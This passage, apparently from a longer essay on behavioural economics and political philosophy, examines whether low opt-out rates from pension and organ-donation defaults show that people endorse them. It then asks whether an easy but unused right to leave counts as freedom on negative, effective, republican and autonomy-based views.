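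More students chose to join the arrangement than stayed in it when the government had set it up. Inertia would produce the opposite result. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were reacting against pressure to behave in a particular way. However, the scenario was hypothetical, and students were told about the government's role and then had to answer a question about it, so inertia had little chance to affect their answers. Arad and Rubinstein note that George Loewenstein and colleagues had earlier found no change in behaviour when people learned that there was a default.

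Even a few such people widen the range of possible support in the donor example. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers do the opposite of whatever the law presumes. They then account for all of the opt-outs under one default and a third of the sign-ups under the other. Only 20 per cent of drivers clearly want to donate, nobody clearly wants not to, and 70 per cent go along with either default. Support could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on what the other 80 per cent want.

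These students offer mild support for the easy-exit claim, because people who notice a default and resent it can evidently leave. But they also make opt-outs harder to interpret. If a student would have joined the savings arrangement on her own but leaves because the government put her in it, her opt-out is little evidence of whether the arrangement suits her.

A high opt-out rate can also have causes unrelated to the default's quality. When Sweden partly privatised its state pension, the government set a default investment fund but ran a massive publicity campaign urging people to choose their own from more than 450 others. Sunstein and Thaler report that very few Swedes ended up in the default. The most popular choice, with about 5 per cent of the market, was a fund that invested mainly in internet stocks. It was too early in 2003 to say how well people had chosen, but the campaign is enough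 to explain why they left the default, even if it was a good one.

### What consistent choosers reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out how much a researcher can learn about preferences when choices depend on the default. They call a person consistent if she would choose the same option whichever default she faced. Nobody can tell from a single decision whether a particular employee is consistent, because someone who stays enrolled might have joined anyway or might simply have followed the default. But a researcher can estimate how many people are consistent, and what they prefer, on four assumptions:

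- how much a person wants an option does not depend on whether it is the default;
- the people who face one default are similar to those who face the other;
- a consistent person prefers the option she chooses;
- nobody acts against a default because it is the default.

Goldin and Reck apply the method used in the donor example to the two enrolment rates at the company Madrian and Shea studied, 49.1 and 85.9 per cent. On those figures, 49.1 per cent of employees would be in the plan whatever the default, and 14.1 per cent would be out of it. Of these two groups combined, 63.2 per cent of the staff, 77.7 per cent prefer to be enrolled. The other 36.8 per cent of employees follow the default.

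The third assumption is probably the weakest. An employee might refuse to enrol under either default because she gives too much weight to this month's pay, and Goldin and Reck's method would count her mistake as a preference. In an experiment that Sunstein and Thaler describe, Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their pension statements, then showed them the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. A consistent choice is still better evidence of preference than a passive one, but it isn't conclusive if active choices can match people's preferences this poorly.

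Even if all four assumptions hold, they don't show what the followers prefer, so support across the whole staff could be between 49.1 and 85.9 per cent. If some employees act against defaults, Goldin and Reck can conclude only that support is at least 35 per cent.

To get a single figure, a researcher has to assume something about how the followers' preferences relate to those of consistent employees. The simplest assumption is that the two groups have the same preferences on average, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. They find reason to doubt it. When they divide the staff by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with more consistent employees are also the groups in which more of the consistent employees want to be enrolled. Followers therefore seem likely to be less keen on the plan than everyone else. Goldin and Reck try several alternatives:

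| Assumption about followers | Followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| No keener than consistent employees | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, people follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

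On most of these assumptions a clear majority of employees want to be in the plan, which supports Sunstein and Thaler's view of automatic enrolment. The case for the opt-out is weaker, because on the last two assumptions between 25 and 31 per cent of employees would rather be outside the plan, but only about 14 per cent left it. About half of the employees who wanted to leave therefore stayed, and an opt-out rate used to measure dissatisfaction does not include them.

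How serious this is depends on how much those people lose. Under the assumption in the last row, they stay because the choice matters little to them, so they lose little if the opt-out fails to reach them. If they stay for other reasons, such as having no time to think about pensions, some may lose a lot.

### Real costs and apparent costs

Economists can put a dollar figure on what keeps people in a default. The company Madrian and Shea studied added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 per cent of salary. Take an employee on $40,000 who would like to contribute 6 per cent but stays at the default of 3 per cent. He passes up $600 a year from his employer, if he stays the two years it takes to earn the right to that money. If he knows this and still does nothing, he behaves as if changing his rate would cost him at least $600. Economists call this an as-if cost, because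 it describes his behaviour whether or not changing the rate would be that much trouble.

The figure creates a dilemma for the easy-exit claim. If changing the rate really is $600 worth of trouble to him, leaving is not easy, and the claim loses its premise. If it really takes him only a few minutes, something else is keeping him at 3 per cent. His staying is then poor evidence that he wants to be there, and the planner can no longer point to the low opt-out rate as a sign that people are content.

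The dilemma doesn't arise for someone who is already close to what he wants. An employee who would gain only $5 by leaving the default may reasonably not bother, even if the change takes ten minutes. For him, leaving is easy, and staying is fair evidence that the default suits him well enough. So the inference from a low opt-out rate can be sound, but a planner needs separate evidence that most people have little to gain by leaving, because the rate doesn't show this.

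It is hard to tell how much of an as-if cost is real. Goldin and Reck point out that different theories of behaviour can fit the same data but imply different things about what is good for people. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compare several possible reasons people keep the default: the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring, which means letting the default influence what contribution rate seems suitable. In models with realistic values, the best default and the gain from setting it both depend on which reason is assumed.

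They also depend on which of a person's choices the researcher treats as a guide to her welfare. Someone who always plans to start saving next month chooses to spend now and save later, and the best default for her depends on which choice the researcher trusts.

### When minimising opt-outs works

Despite this, Bernheim and colleagues found in their simulations that minimising opt-outs does little harm even when another default would be better. Two later papers found conditions under which a planner should instead maximise opt-outs. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) explain how both results can be right.

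In their model, each worker in a pension plan has an ideal contribution rate. Staying at the default saves him the effort of opting out but leaves him at a rate that is not quite ideal. He opts out when β times the gain from reaching his ideal rate is at least as large as the effort. He weighs the two correctly if β is 1, but gives the gain half the weight it deserves if β is 0.5.

Suppose opting out takes effort worth $60 to each worker. With a β of 1, everyone who would lose less than $60 by staying with the default stays. Some of them lose almost nothing, because their ideal rate is close to the default, while others lose nearly $60. When opting out takes little effort, the ideal rates of those who stay are spread roughly evenly on either side of the default, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. The average loss is then a third of the largest, or $20. Workers who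 stay each save $60 of effort and lose $20 on average, so their average net gain is $40.

With a lower β, workers put up with larger losses before they leave:

| β | Largest loss that workers accept | Average loss of those who stay | Effort they save | Average net gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.5 | $120 | $40 | $60 | $20 |
| 0.25 | $240 | $80 | $60 | −$20 |

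The net gain is the effort multiplied by 1 − 1/(3β), which is positive when β is more than a third. People who stay are then better off on average than if they had gone to the trouble of leaving, and a planner should keep opt-outs low. If β is less than a third, they are worse off on average, and the planner should set a default so unattractive that people leave it and choose for themselves. The same low opt-out rate can therefore mean that staying helps people in one company and harms them in another, depending on a bias that can't be inferred from the rate.

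A β below a third would be a very large bias in a single decision, but small biases can add up if people face the same decision every day. The procrastinator who loses $1,460 in a year to avoid an effort worth $20 gives each day's loss 80 per cent of its proper weight, yet over the year she behaves as if she gave the gain from leaving less than a seventieth of its value.

The model also supports the easy-exit claim in one respect. If the effort of leaving falls from $60 to $6, every dollar figure in the table falls by 90%. A worker with a β of 0.25 can then lose at most $24 by staying, instead of $240. An easy exit limits how much people can lose from a default if they weigh the effort of leaving against the gain, even badly, but it doesn't protect people who never think about leaving.

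Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that choosing the default with the fewest opt-outs is approximately right if workers' ideal saving rates are unrelated to their biases and to how hard they find it to opt out. Otherwise, the planner should give some workers more weight than others. Suppose the workers who can least afford to save also find opting out hardest. Counting every opt-out equally would ignore their greater difficulty and tend to favour a default that suits other workers.

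Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell were more confident in the first version of the paper, subtitled "The Case for Opt-Out Minimization", where they concluded that the rule has "a solid and general normative foundation". The 2024 revision recommends weighted versions of the rule and says a few rules of thumb perform reasonably well in practice.

When there are only a few options, as with organ donation or a short list of health plans, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that minimising opt-outs is approximately right even if biases are large. The reason seems to be that, as opting out becomes almost effortless, hardly anyone stays with an option he doesn't want, so those who stay are mostly people for whom the default is best. Minimising opt-outs is therefore a reasonable guide when nearly everyone who wants to leave does so, but it is less helpful in the donor example, where 60 per cent of drivers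 stay with whichever default is set and some of them may have a strong preference. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's simulations suggest that their approximations hold up for a range of reasonable settings in which opting out takes substantial effort.

They also consider planners who want something different from what choosers want, because they think people save too little or because the choice benefits others. If the outside benefit is large, the best default may be well above the rate most popular with workers, and more people will opt out. So a planner who wants more organ donors, or more saving, may have good reason not to minimise opt-outs. He also can't cite the rule as evidence that he is merely giving people what they want.

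The model's most serious limitation is that it assumes workers already know which rate they want. It includes the effort of filling in forms or visiting an office, but Bernheim and Mueller Gastell explicitly leave out the effort of deciding on a rate. At Roshan, the Afghan phone company, that effort seemed to be a large part of why employees stayed at their default. The strongest theoretical support for minimising opt-outs therefore doesn't account for one of the most likely reasons people stay.

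### Who moves in time

Inertia does not seem to be the only thing keeping employees in pension plans. If it were, it should keep people out of a plan about as firmly as it keeps them in. But Sunstein and Thaler say that in companies that add to employees' contributions, most employees eventually join even when they have to sign up, and that automatic enrolment mainly gets them in sooner. Very few of those enrolled automatically leave once they realise they are in the plan.

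A high opt-in rate is better evidence of what employees want than a low opt-out rate, because joining takes a deliberate act. It also narrows the range of possible support. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* puts participation after one year at about 50 per cent where employees have to call the provider to enrol, and at over 90 per cent where they have to call to opt out. If the first figure later rose to 80 per cent and the second stayed at 90, real support would lie between 80 and 90 per cent, and the default would decide the outcome for only one employee in ten. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell cite later work by Choukhmane as evidence that default effects may be temporary for many workers.

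For these workers, the easy-exit claim looks fairly strong. The default has more effect on when they start saving than on whether they save, and those who start outside the plan eventually act on their preferences. But if most employees would have joined anyway, automatic enrolment does less for them than the first year's figures suggest.

Workers who stay at a company long enough to join its plan are not typical of everyone it hires. Goldin and Reck find that employees who are likely to leave within two years disproportionately prefer not to participate, with good reason. At the company they studied, employees had to stay two years before they could keep the employer's contributions. Someone who expects to leave after eighteen months therefore has the most to gain from opting out early, but also has the least time to do it.

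## Whether an unused right to leave counts as freedom

Many people who would be better off outside a pension plan never use their right to leave it. Whether enrolling them by default makes them less free depends partly on what freedom is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

In a hypothetical case, an employer pays 3 per cent of a worker's salary into a pension plan, as it does for everyone who hasn't objected. She could stop the payments with a short email, and nobody would hold it against her, but this has never occurred to her. She would probably do better to leave the plan and pay off her high-interest credit card debt, but she hasn't thought about that either. Her position looks quite different on each of four conceptions of liberty.

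### Options that nobody blocks

On the negative view of liberty, other people make a person unfree only by actually constraining her. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) lists Isaiah Berlin, Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner among those who hold this view. Berlin compared a person's options to open doors, and thought that someone who prefers to sit still is no less free than someone who walks through them. On this view, the worker is free to leave the plan even though she will never send the email, because nobody would stop her.

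Sunstein and Thaler mostly rely on this conception, which supports the easy-exit claim but may also count a difficult exit as enough for freedom. Steiner holds that one person makes another unfree to do something only by making it impossible. On his account, the worker would still be free to leave if she had to fill in a forty-page form and deliver it to an office in another city, so requiring that leaving be easy would add little or nothing.

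Carter gives ease more weight because he counts the combinations of actions a person can perform as well as the single actions. A worker who needs a day to deliver the opt-out form can't both leave the plan and spend that day with her children. If a short email is enough, she can leave the plan and still do almost anything else that day.

But if combinations count, a default does remove an option. Before the employer introduced automatic enrolment, the worker could do nothing and receive her full pay. Now she has to send an email to get it. But she can also now save without doing anything, which she couldn't before.

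In *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy*, Nissan-Rozen raises the same difficulty with Thaler and Sunstein's proposal that couples about to marry should have a prenuptial agreement by default. If signing an agreement that the law presumes is a different option from signing one the couple had to ask for, the government has replaced one option with another. The two might well differ for a couple who think asking for an agreement shows distrust.

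Thaler and Sunstein therefore need a way to tell which features of a situation are part of an option and which only surround it. They also define a nudge as something that affects real people but that a perfectly rational agent would ignore. This definition would separate the two kinds of features if rational agents could care about only certain things, but Nissan-Rozen doubts that they obviously have this limit. Nissan-Rozen borrows the example of Schiphol airport, which had a small picture of a fly painted on its urinals to improve men's aim. A man could rationally have a strong preference against urinating on pictures of living creatures, and the airport has removed his option of using a urinal without one.

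Nissan-Rozen accepts that, in practice, people mostly agree about which interventions leave the options unchanged. The worker has lost very little, and any other default would have deprived somebody of a similar combination. The objection shows that defaults replace some options with others, not that they leave people with fewer. To decide whether a replacement is bad, we need to know which options matter to the person, and we can't learn that by counting unblocked options.

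On the negative view, the worker's freedom also doesn't depend on what the worker knows. A prisoner whose cell door is unlocked is free to leave, even if he believes it is locked and never tries it. Most people would add that this freedom does him little good.

### Being effectively able to leave

Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, distinguishes the nominal from the effective ability to reverse a nudge. A worker has nominal freedom to leave if she has the right to. Her freedom is effective if she is realistically able to notice the right and use it. Rebonato, who had also criticised libertarian paternalism in a 2012 book, argues roughly as follows:

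1. Libertarian paternalists make much of how easily people can reverse a nudge.
2. Effective ability to reverse it matters more than how easy reversal is in theory.
3. Anchoring, framing and status quo bias, the tendency to favour the present arrangement, all reduce effective ability.
4. Libertarian paternalists themselves maintain that these biases are powerful.

Stronger evidence that nudges work therefore weakens the claim that people can effectively escape them. This is awkward for Thaler and Sunstein, whose argument requires people to be biased enough for defaults to help them but alert enough for the opt-out to protect them.

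The third step needs some care, however. People who never borrow from their local library are usually still able to. A default can likewise keep many people in place without making any of them unable to leave, if they have no particular reason to go. Rebonato needs evidence that people stay even when they have a good reason to leave.

The size of a default effect doesn't show how much effective freedom people have. Suppose that in one company, 90 per cent of workers who lose $2,000 a year by staying in a default opt out, as do 5 per cent of those who lose $20. In another company, only 6 per cent opt out, regardless of how much they lose. If nearly everyone in both companies loses just $20, the opt-out rates will be almost the same. Yet workers with a serious reason to leave can evidently do so in the first company, while in the second the right to leave is largely nominal. The evidence on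 inertia suggests that most real defaults fall somewhere between these extremes.

Effective freedom also varies from person to person. Two colleagues may have the same contract and the same email address for opting out, but one checks every payslip, while the other has a second job and struggles with the language the company uses in its letters. On the negative view, the default leaves them equally free, but on the effective view, it leaves the second colleague less free than the first, and she may well be less able to afford the deduction.

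Sunstein draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that because time and attention are limited, people often cannot easily choose or do not want to, and that defaults can be especially valuable to those who are busy or poor. A worker who doesn't have to study pensions can think about her rent, her children or a better job. Even if the default leaves her with little control over her pension, it may increase what she can do in the rest of her life.

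This seems to be the best reply to Rebonato, but it depends on the default being a good one. The worker with the credit card debt saved an evening of thought but paid a year's interest. Because she has little time, she benefits more from a good default but is also less likely to opt out of a bad one.

Sunstein suggests deciding between a default and a required choice by comparing the costs of making decisions with the costs of errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, each of whom would pay $50 to avoid deciding about a pension. Requiring a choice costs them $50,000 in total, assuming everyone chooses correctly. A default that suits 850 of them costs each of the other 150 $300, or $45,000 in total, if none of them opts out. The default is slightly better by this measure, but it leaves each of those 150 workers $250 worse off than a required choice would, in order to save their colleagues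 some trouble. The increase in overall welfare may make that acceptable, but it doesn't show that the 150 were effectively free to leave.

The easy opt-out spares the worker with the debt a difficult procedure, but she hasn't got as far as starting one. Sending her a letter to ask whether she still wants the deduction would probably increase her effective freedom more than shortening the opt-out email further.

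### Avoiding an influence and undoing its result

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, while Rebonato asks whether people can reverse it. An influence is avoidable if a person can escape it before it works, and reversible if she can undo its result afterwards. The two can come apart, as some of the standard examples show:

| Influence | Avoiding it | Reversing its result |
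|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a pension | Object before the first deduction | Stop later deductions, though the money already paid in may be out of reach |
| Fruit at the front of a cafeteria | Walk on to the desserts | Impossible once the meal is over |
| Telling a patient that 90 in 100 are alive five years after an operation, instead of that 10 are dead | Work out the other description | Impossible after the operation |
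| A subliminal message | Impossible, since nobody notices it | Depends on what the message led the person to do |

Defenders of nudges have good reason to prefer avoidability to reversibility, since a cafeteria's food arrangement could hardly count as a nudge if nudges had to be reversible. Schmidt reports that Chris Mills even argues that nudging doesn't dominate people as long as they can easily resist it. But avoiding an influence requires attention at a particular moment. For a pension, that may be someone's first day in a new job, when she has a pile of other papers to sign. If the choice is reversible, she can also change it on any later day.

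People can also avoid an influence only if they know about it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff call this an external condition. They add an internal condition from Saghai, that the person has enough attention and self-restraint to resist. They ask whether people will always meet this internal condition, given that planners want to nudge them because their rationality is limited. Reversing a result requires much the same knowledge, attention and self-restraint.

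So Rebonato's distinction applies to both avoiding and reversing a default, because a person may be able to do either in name only. The worker failed to avoid enrolment and is unlikely to reverse it. If she did leave after three years, she would still have paid three years of interest on her debt. A plan that refunded recent contributions to anyone who left would protect her better than one that only stopped future deductions, but she would still have to notice the plan.

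### Another's unchecked power

A slave is not free even if his master is kind and never interferes with him. Republican philosophers take cases like this to show that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. For Philip Pettit, the best known of them today, it means not being subject to a power that one doesn't control. On this view, if someone can interfere with my choice as he pleases, I am unfree even if he never does.

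For Pettit, an obstacle makes a person's choice less free only if the person doesn't control the obstacle. In an example that Schmidt adapts from him, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, and the partner agrees to return it on 24 hours' notice. The partner keeps him from the candy but doesn't make him unfree, because he controls the arrangement.

A person can have control without doing anything. Schmidt explains this with Pettit's comparison to riding a horse. A rider has active control when she pulls on the reins. If the horse is already going where she wants, she has virtual control, because she would pull if it turned. If she doesn't mind where it goes, she has reserve control, because she could steer as soon as she began to mind.

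The worker's right to leave gives her control only if she would use it when the plan stopped suiting her, which is again the condition for effective freedom. A rider who lets the reins go slack keeps this kind of control because she knows she is on a horse and would notice if it turned off the road. The worker is more like a rider who has fallen asleep, so her unused opt-out gives little support to the easy-exit claim.

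Her opt-out also controls only whether she is in the plan, so it does little to limit the employer's power to set new defaults. The employer can raise the default rate to 6 per cent next year, or move everybody's money to another fund, and she would have to notice and object each time.

Till Grüne-Yanoff made this objection to government nudging in 2012. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he argued that permission to nudge increases a government's arbitrary power over its citizens, and that the "mere mandate" to do so therefore reduces their liberty. Sunstein usually replies to people who distrust officials that nudges contain a "safety valve", since people can go their own way, and that mandates and bans are far riskier. Schmidt thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because someone can hold power over me without removing any of my options.

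Schmidt nevertheless defends nudging. He reconstructs the critics' argument in four steps:

1. The power to nudge is a power to influence people's lives.
2. Such a power is "alien control" unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly.
3. They can control it only if the power and its use are suitably transparent.
4. Nudging by its nature can't be suitably transparent.

Schmidt rejects the fourth step. Critics often assume that governments have to keep nudges secret for them to work, but he cites an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues on advance medical directives, in which disclosing the default didn't weaken it. He expects most people who discover a nudge that suits them to go along with it, and only a few to rebel. If transparency does weaken some nudges, he thinks governments should accept the loss.

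The experiment supports Schmidt's argument more than it supports the easy-exit claim. If people stay in a default just as often after someone has explained it to them, a planner can be open about the default without weakening it. But then the explanation hasn't led many people to leave, either. They may have agreed with the default, or knowing about it may not have been enough to get them to act.

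Critics may also demand too much transparency, since hardly any policy would count as transparent if everyone had to recognise every instance of it. Schmidt asks only that a watchful person, a standard he takes from Luc Bovens, could identify a nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. He points out that rules on car safety, prescription drugs and European farm subsidies also affect what people can buy, and most are harder to understand than a change from opt-in to opt-out.

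Citizens need control as well as transparency. Following Pettit, Schmidt holds that they must be able to influence policy in a direction they intend, and must share this influence equally. This requires elections, but also courts, regulators, a free press and public interest groups that contest what officials do. Individuals don't have to take part in every decision, as long as they or someone acting for them could contest a policy that went against their interests.

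One advantage of this answer is that it requires much less attention from the worker. An opt-out protects only those who notice it, but one journalist or trade union official who spots a bad default can get it changed for thousands of people who never read their payslips. If attention is as scarce as Sunstein says, that is a strong reason to look for protection beyond the opt-out.

However, Schmidt's defence makes the opt-out look almost unnecessary. If democratic control keeps a pension default from dominating the worker, it should do the same for a compulsory pension, as it does for traffic laws. A republican can therefore accept the default, but can't say that the right to leave makes it compatible with freedom.

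It is also doubtful whether a citizen really has control that she shares with millions of others. A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Joseph Heath complained that Pettit moves too quickly from a person who gives a friend the key to his liquor cabinet to a citizen of a democracy. The friend has the key because its owner handed it over, and must return it when asked. The worker never handed over control, and she can't recover it with her vote alone. An easy opt-out, unlike democratic control, lets one person reject an arrangement that most of her fellow citizens support.

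The planner in her case is an employer, and Schmidt considers private nudges a large source of alien control. Companies rarely explain their choice architecture and don't have to answer for it to the people it affects. Schmidt argues that governments should limit this power, for example by banning harmful defaults or requiring better ones, and that people who worry about domination should therefore often want more public nudging. Sometimes the threat of regulation would be enough to restrain companies. But until a rule protects her, an easy opt-out is her main check on her employer.

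### Governing one's own choices

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different worry in 2010. They compared a driver who wears a seat belt because she fears a fine with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer acceptable options, but she has weighed them and decided. The man still has all his options, yet he didn't really decide to brush his teeth. Hausman and Welch conclude that the subliminal message may be the greater threat to liberty, "broadly conceived", because it weakens his control over his own evaluations and deliberation.

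This idea of liberty is close to autonomy, or control over one's own choices. An opt-out alone can't secure it, so the man with the toothbrush may lack it even though he can stop brushing whenever he likes. Hausman and Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, call the shaping of people's choices "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces this control. Thaler and Sunstein, however, describe libertarian paternalism as a relatively weak form of paternalism.

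The comparison is convincing for subliminal messages, which Thaler and Sunstein also reject, but less so for defaults. Sunstein replies that automatic enrolment hides nothing, and that if the right to opt out isn't clear, "there is a problem". The default also doesn't seem to have tampered with the worker's evaluation of pensions, because she hasn't made one. She would have no more control over her deliberation if the default were zero and she had never thought of joining. Some defaults do affect how people judge their options, by acting as advice or by changing what they get used to, and the argument is stronger against those.

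Hausman and Welch also reply that a choice someone has shaped on purpose still differs from one shaped by chance. Even if the worker's decision would have been just as thoughtless under another default, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". This is plausible, but the complaint is now about who influences her and no longer about her control over her own thinking. Schmidt too reads it as a worry about power.

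Hausman (2022) observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that nudges try to correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that produce them. A default that gets the worker to save because she doesn't think about saving leaves her thinking about it as little as before. In his review of Sunstein, Waldron similarly wished that someone could make him a better chooser instead of taking advantage of his thoughtlessness.

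In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, the post that drew the comment about Pettit, Heath thinks that Waldron has the wrong picture of autonomy. People govern themselves partly by arranging their surroundings. Someone who expects to forget some papers in the morning leans them against the front door, and nobody thinks he should have improved his memory instead. One person keeps junk food at home and eats it in moderation, while another can't, so he keeps none and relies on being too lazy to go to the shop. Heath regards both as autonomous. People also hand such tasks to friends and partners, so influence from others need not violate a person's autonomy. Whether it does depends on whether she would endorse the influence.

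The same commenter objected that what a person would endorse isn't the same as what she does endorse. A man who clears the snacks from his own cupboards is exercising self-control, but if the government clears them for him, it may just be taking his food. The worker never asked her employer to manage her savings. She might approve if she thought about it, or she might remember her debt and be annoyed.

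Sunstein's argument that people may choose not to choose has a similar weakness. He is surely right that relying on a default can be an exercise of agency. A new employee who says that she trusts the company's pension department and would rather think about something else has made a decision, and it would be disrespectful to make her study the options. But three employees may all keep the same default for different reasons. One has decided to rely on it, another would have decided to if asked, and a third would have refused if asked. Only the first has chosen not to choose. Sunstein says that defaults work partly through inertia, which he calls a bias, so he can't assume that most people who keep a default have chosen to rely on it.

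Nissan-Rozen takes from the philosopher Susan Hurley an account of autonomy in which people govern themselves by working out, with the help of others, which reasons make the best sense of what they do. Irrational behaviour needn't threaten autonomy, since discovering it can start this process. On this account, nudges are acceptable if planners introduce them in ways that encourage people to deliberate. A pension default with a yearly conversation about whether it still suits the worker would pass this test more easily than one she never hears about, even if both had the same opt-out. But nobody can deliberate about everything, and a person who thinks hard about her work and family may be thoroughly autonomous without ever forming a view about her pension.

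### Whether the option protects those who care most

Grüne-Yanoff's second argument in 2012 was that libertarian paternalism also fails to justify its limits on freedom in a way that liberals can accept. Liberals hold that people may value different things and that each person's welfare depends on her own values. Sunstein and Thaler try to respect this by appealing to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited ability to reason and enough willpower. But planners can't easily find out what people would choose under those conditions, and their choices would still differ. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that almost any nudge will steer some people against their own true preferences.

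Defenders answer that people who disagree with a default can opt out. In their view, even if few people use the option, it protects those who care most about avoiding the default, because they have the strongest reason to look for a way to opt out.

An easy opt-out works well for some people. Someone whose religion forbids earning interest will probably ask where her pension contributions go, since she asks the same about her bank account. A compulsory plan would force her to act against her conscience. An opt-out lets her avoid that by sending an email, even if nobody else ever uses it. Colleagues who never leave also have some reason to value the right, since their own views may change.

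But people can have a lot to lose from a default without caring much about it. The worker with the credit card debt would care if she worked out what the plan was costing her, but she hasn't. The people who most need to leave may also have the least time to find that out, in which case who leaves depends partly on how much attention people can spare.

The value of an unused option to someone depends on how likely she is to use it when she needs it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the worker loses her second job next year, and that leaving the plan would then be worth $1,000 to her. If she would certainly think of leaving, the right is worth $100 to her in advance. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that she would think of it, the right is worth $30. That is more than a compulsory plan would give her, but a planner who counts it as $100 overestimates the protection more than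 threefold.

### Leaving a cultural or religious group

Political theorists had a similar argument about the right to leave a community. Chandran Kukathas argued in the 1990s that a liberal state should largely leave cultural and religious groups alone, even if they treat their members illiberally, as long as members are free to leave. He later argued that having a lot to lose by leaving may affect whether a person goes, but doesn't make her unfree to go. This resembles Steiner's view of the forty-page form.

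Susan Moller Okin answered in 2002 that for many women and girls the right to leave is only formal. Some have little schooling, married young or depend on relatives for a home, and they may have grown up unable to picture another life. She asked for a realistic right of exit, much as Rebonato asks for an effective ability to reverse a nudge. In both debates, critics point out that the conditions that give a person reason to leave can also make her less able to do so.

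The comparison has limits, because opting out of a pension plan takes only an email and doesn't put a worker at risk of losing her family, as leaving a religious community can. Okin also thought that women shouldn't have to give up their culture to escape unfair treatment within it, and a similar but smaller problem arises with pensions. A worker who wants to go on saving, but in a cheaper fund or at a rate that suits low earners, gains little from a right to leave the plan altogether.

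## Easy resistibility as a stricter test

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, but they admit in *Nudge* that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". The bioethicist Saghai (2013) tries to supply one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. He thinks they waver between a weak sense of preserving freedom, which only requires that no option be removed, and a stronger one. A great many influences meet the weak requirement, so calling them freedom-preserving won't reassure anyone who worries about control. Saghai develops the stronger sense, which fewer influences satisfy but which makes the label more reassuring.

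### The conditions

On his account, an influence preserves freedom of choice if and only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person's choice set unchanged or enlarge it. It must also be either fully non-controlling, as rational persuasion is, or substantially non-controlling, meaning that the person could easily avoid doing what it encourages if she did not want to do it.

Defaults usually leave the choice set intact. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, a reply to five commentators, Saghai agrees with one of them, Alan Wertheimer, that losing a trivial option need not make anyone less free. Losing a brand of toothpaste has little effect on what else a person can do, unlike losing a choice of university, which closes off careers.

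To find out whether an influence is substantially non-controlling, Saghai uses a test of easy resistibility. An influence passes if a person who does not want what it promotes can oppose it without effort. She can do so when:

1. she has the capacity to notice the pressure;
2. she has the capacity to inhibit the response that the pressure triggers;
3. neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine the fairly effortless use of those two capacities.

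Saghai argues that even influences that work on people who aren't thinking can meet the first condition, because unconscious processes monitor what people do and alert them when it clashes with their aims. A cyclist riding without paying attention suddenly notices a problem in the road in much the same way. The alert is more likely when a person's preferences are strong and settled.

The third condition excludes the most. Saghai lists time pressure, stress (including the stress of poverty), fatigue, distraction and submission to perceived authority among the things that undermine resistance. He calls an influence a behavioural prod if it works like a nudge and keeps every option open but is hard to resist. One example is a television advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

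A default can be either a nudge or a prod. Saghai accepts one example as a nudge, in which Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, gives patients a generic drug unless they ask for the brand-name version. He assumes that asking carries no penalty. He doesn't test this example against the three conditions, and whether other defaults meet them depends a good deal on the details.

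### A tick-box and a letter

Suppose a driver is filling in a licence application at her kitchen table and reaches a question about organ donation. She will go on the donor register unless she ticks a box, so both options are open to her. She is already reading the form with a pen in her hand, so if she objects to donation, she will probably notice that the default conflicts with her view. She then only has to inhibit the tendency to move on to the next question, and tick the box. Little in her surroundings interferes with her ability to do either, so this default meets all three conditions.

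It would fail the first condition if the box were in small print on page nine, or if the wording made it unclear what a tick meant. It might fail the third if she were filling in the form at a counter, with a clerk waiting and a queue behind her.

Suppose an employer writes to a new employee that it will enrol her in the pension plan next month unless she objects. Her choice set is intact too, and since she can read, she is in some sense able to notice. But the alert Saghai describes depends on a mismatch between what a person wants and what she is doing, and she isn't doing anything. She may have nothing to react to until the deduction appears on a payslip, and then only if she reads it.

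The second condition is hard to apply to the letter. Inhibiting a response means stopping it, as when a diner stops himself from reaching for the cake. The employee's first response is to put the letter aside. If she stops herself, she still has to decide about the pension, write to the company and check that it has acted. Saghai's conditions don't clearly cover having to start and finish a task like this.

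The letter is most likely to fail the third condition. It arrives in her first weeks in a job, from an employer whose judgement she may be inclined to accept. The employer may have done nothing to make her tired or short of money, but Saghai also excludes attempts to steer people who are already under mental strain. The letter would still pass the test if it went to a colleague who had a firm religious objection to earning interest and a quiet evening to deal with it.

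The employer could easily fix most of this by putting the pension question, with the same default, on the form that asks for her bank details. She would then be in nearly the same position as the driver.

### Countering, facilitating and forming preferences

Saghai distinguishes between influences that counter a person's preference, facilitate something she already wanted to do, or form a preference where she had none. One default can do all three to different people. Automatic enrolment counters the preference of an employee who would rather have the cash, facilitates saving for one who has been meaning to join, and may form a preference in one who had no view.

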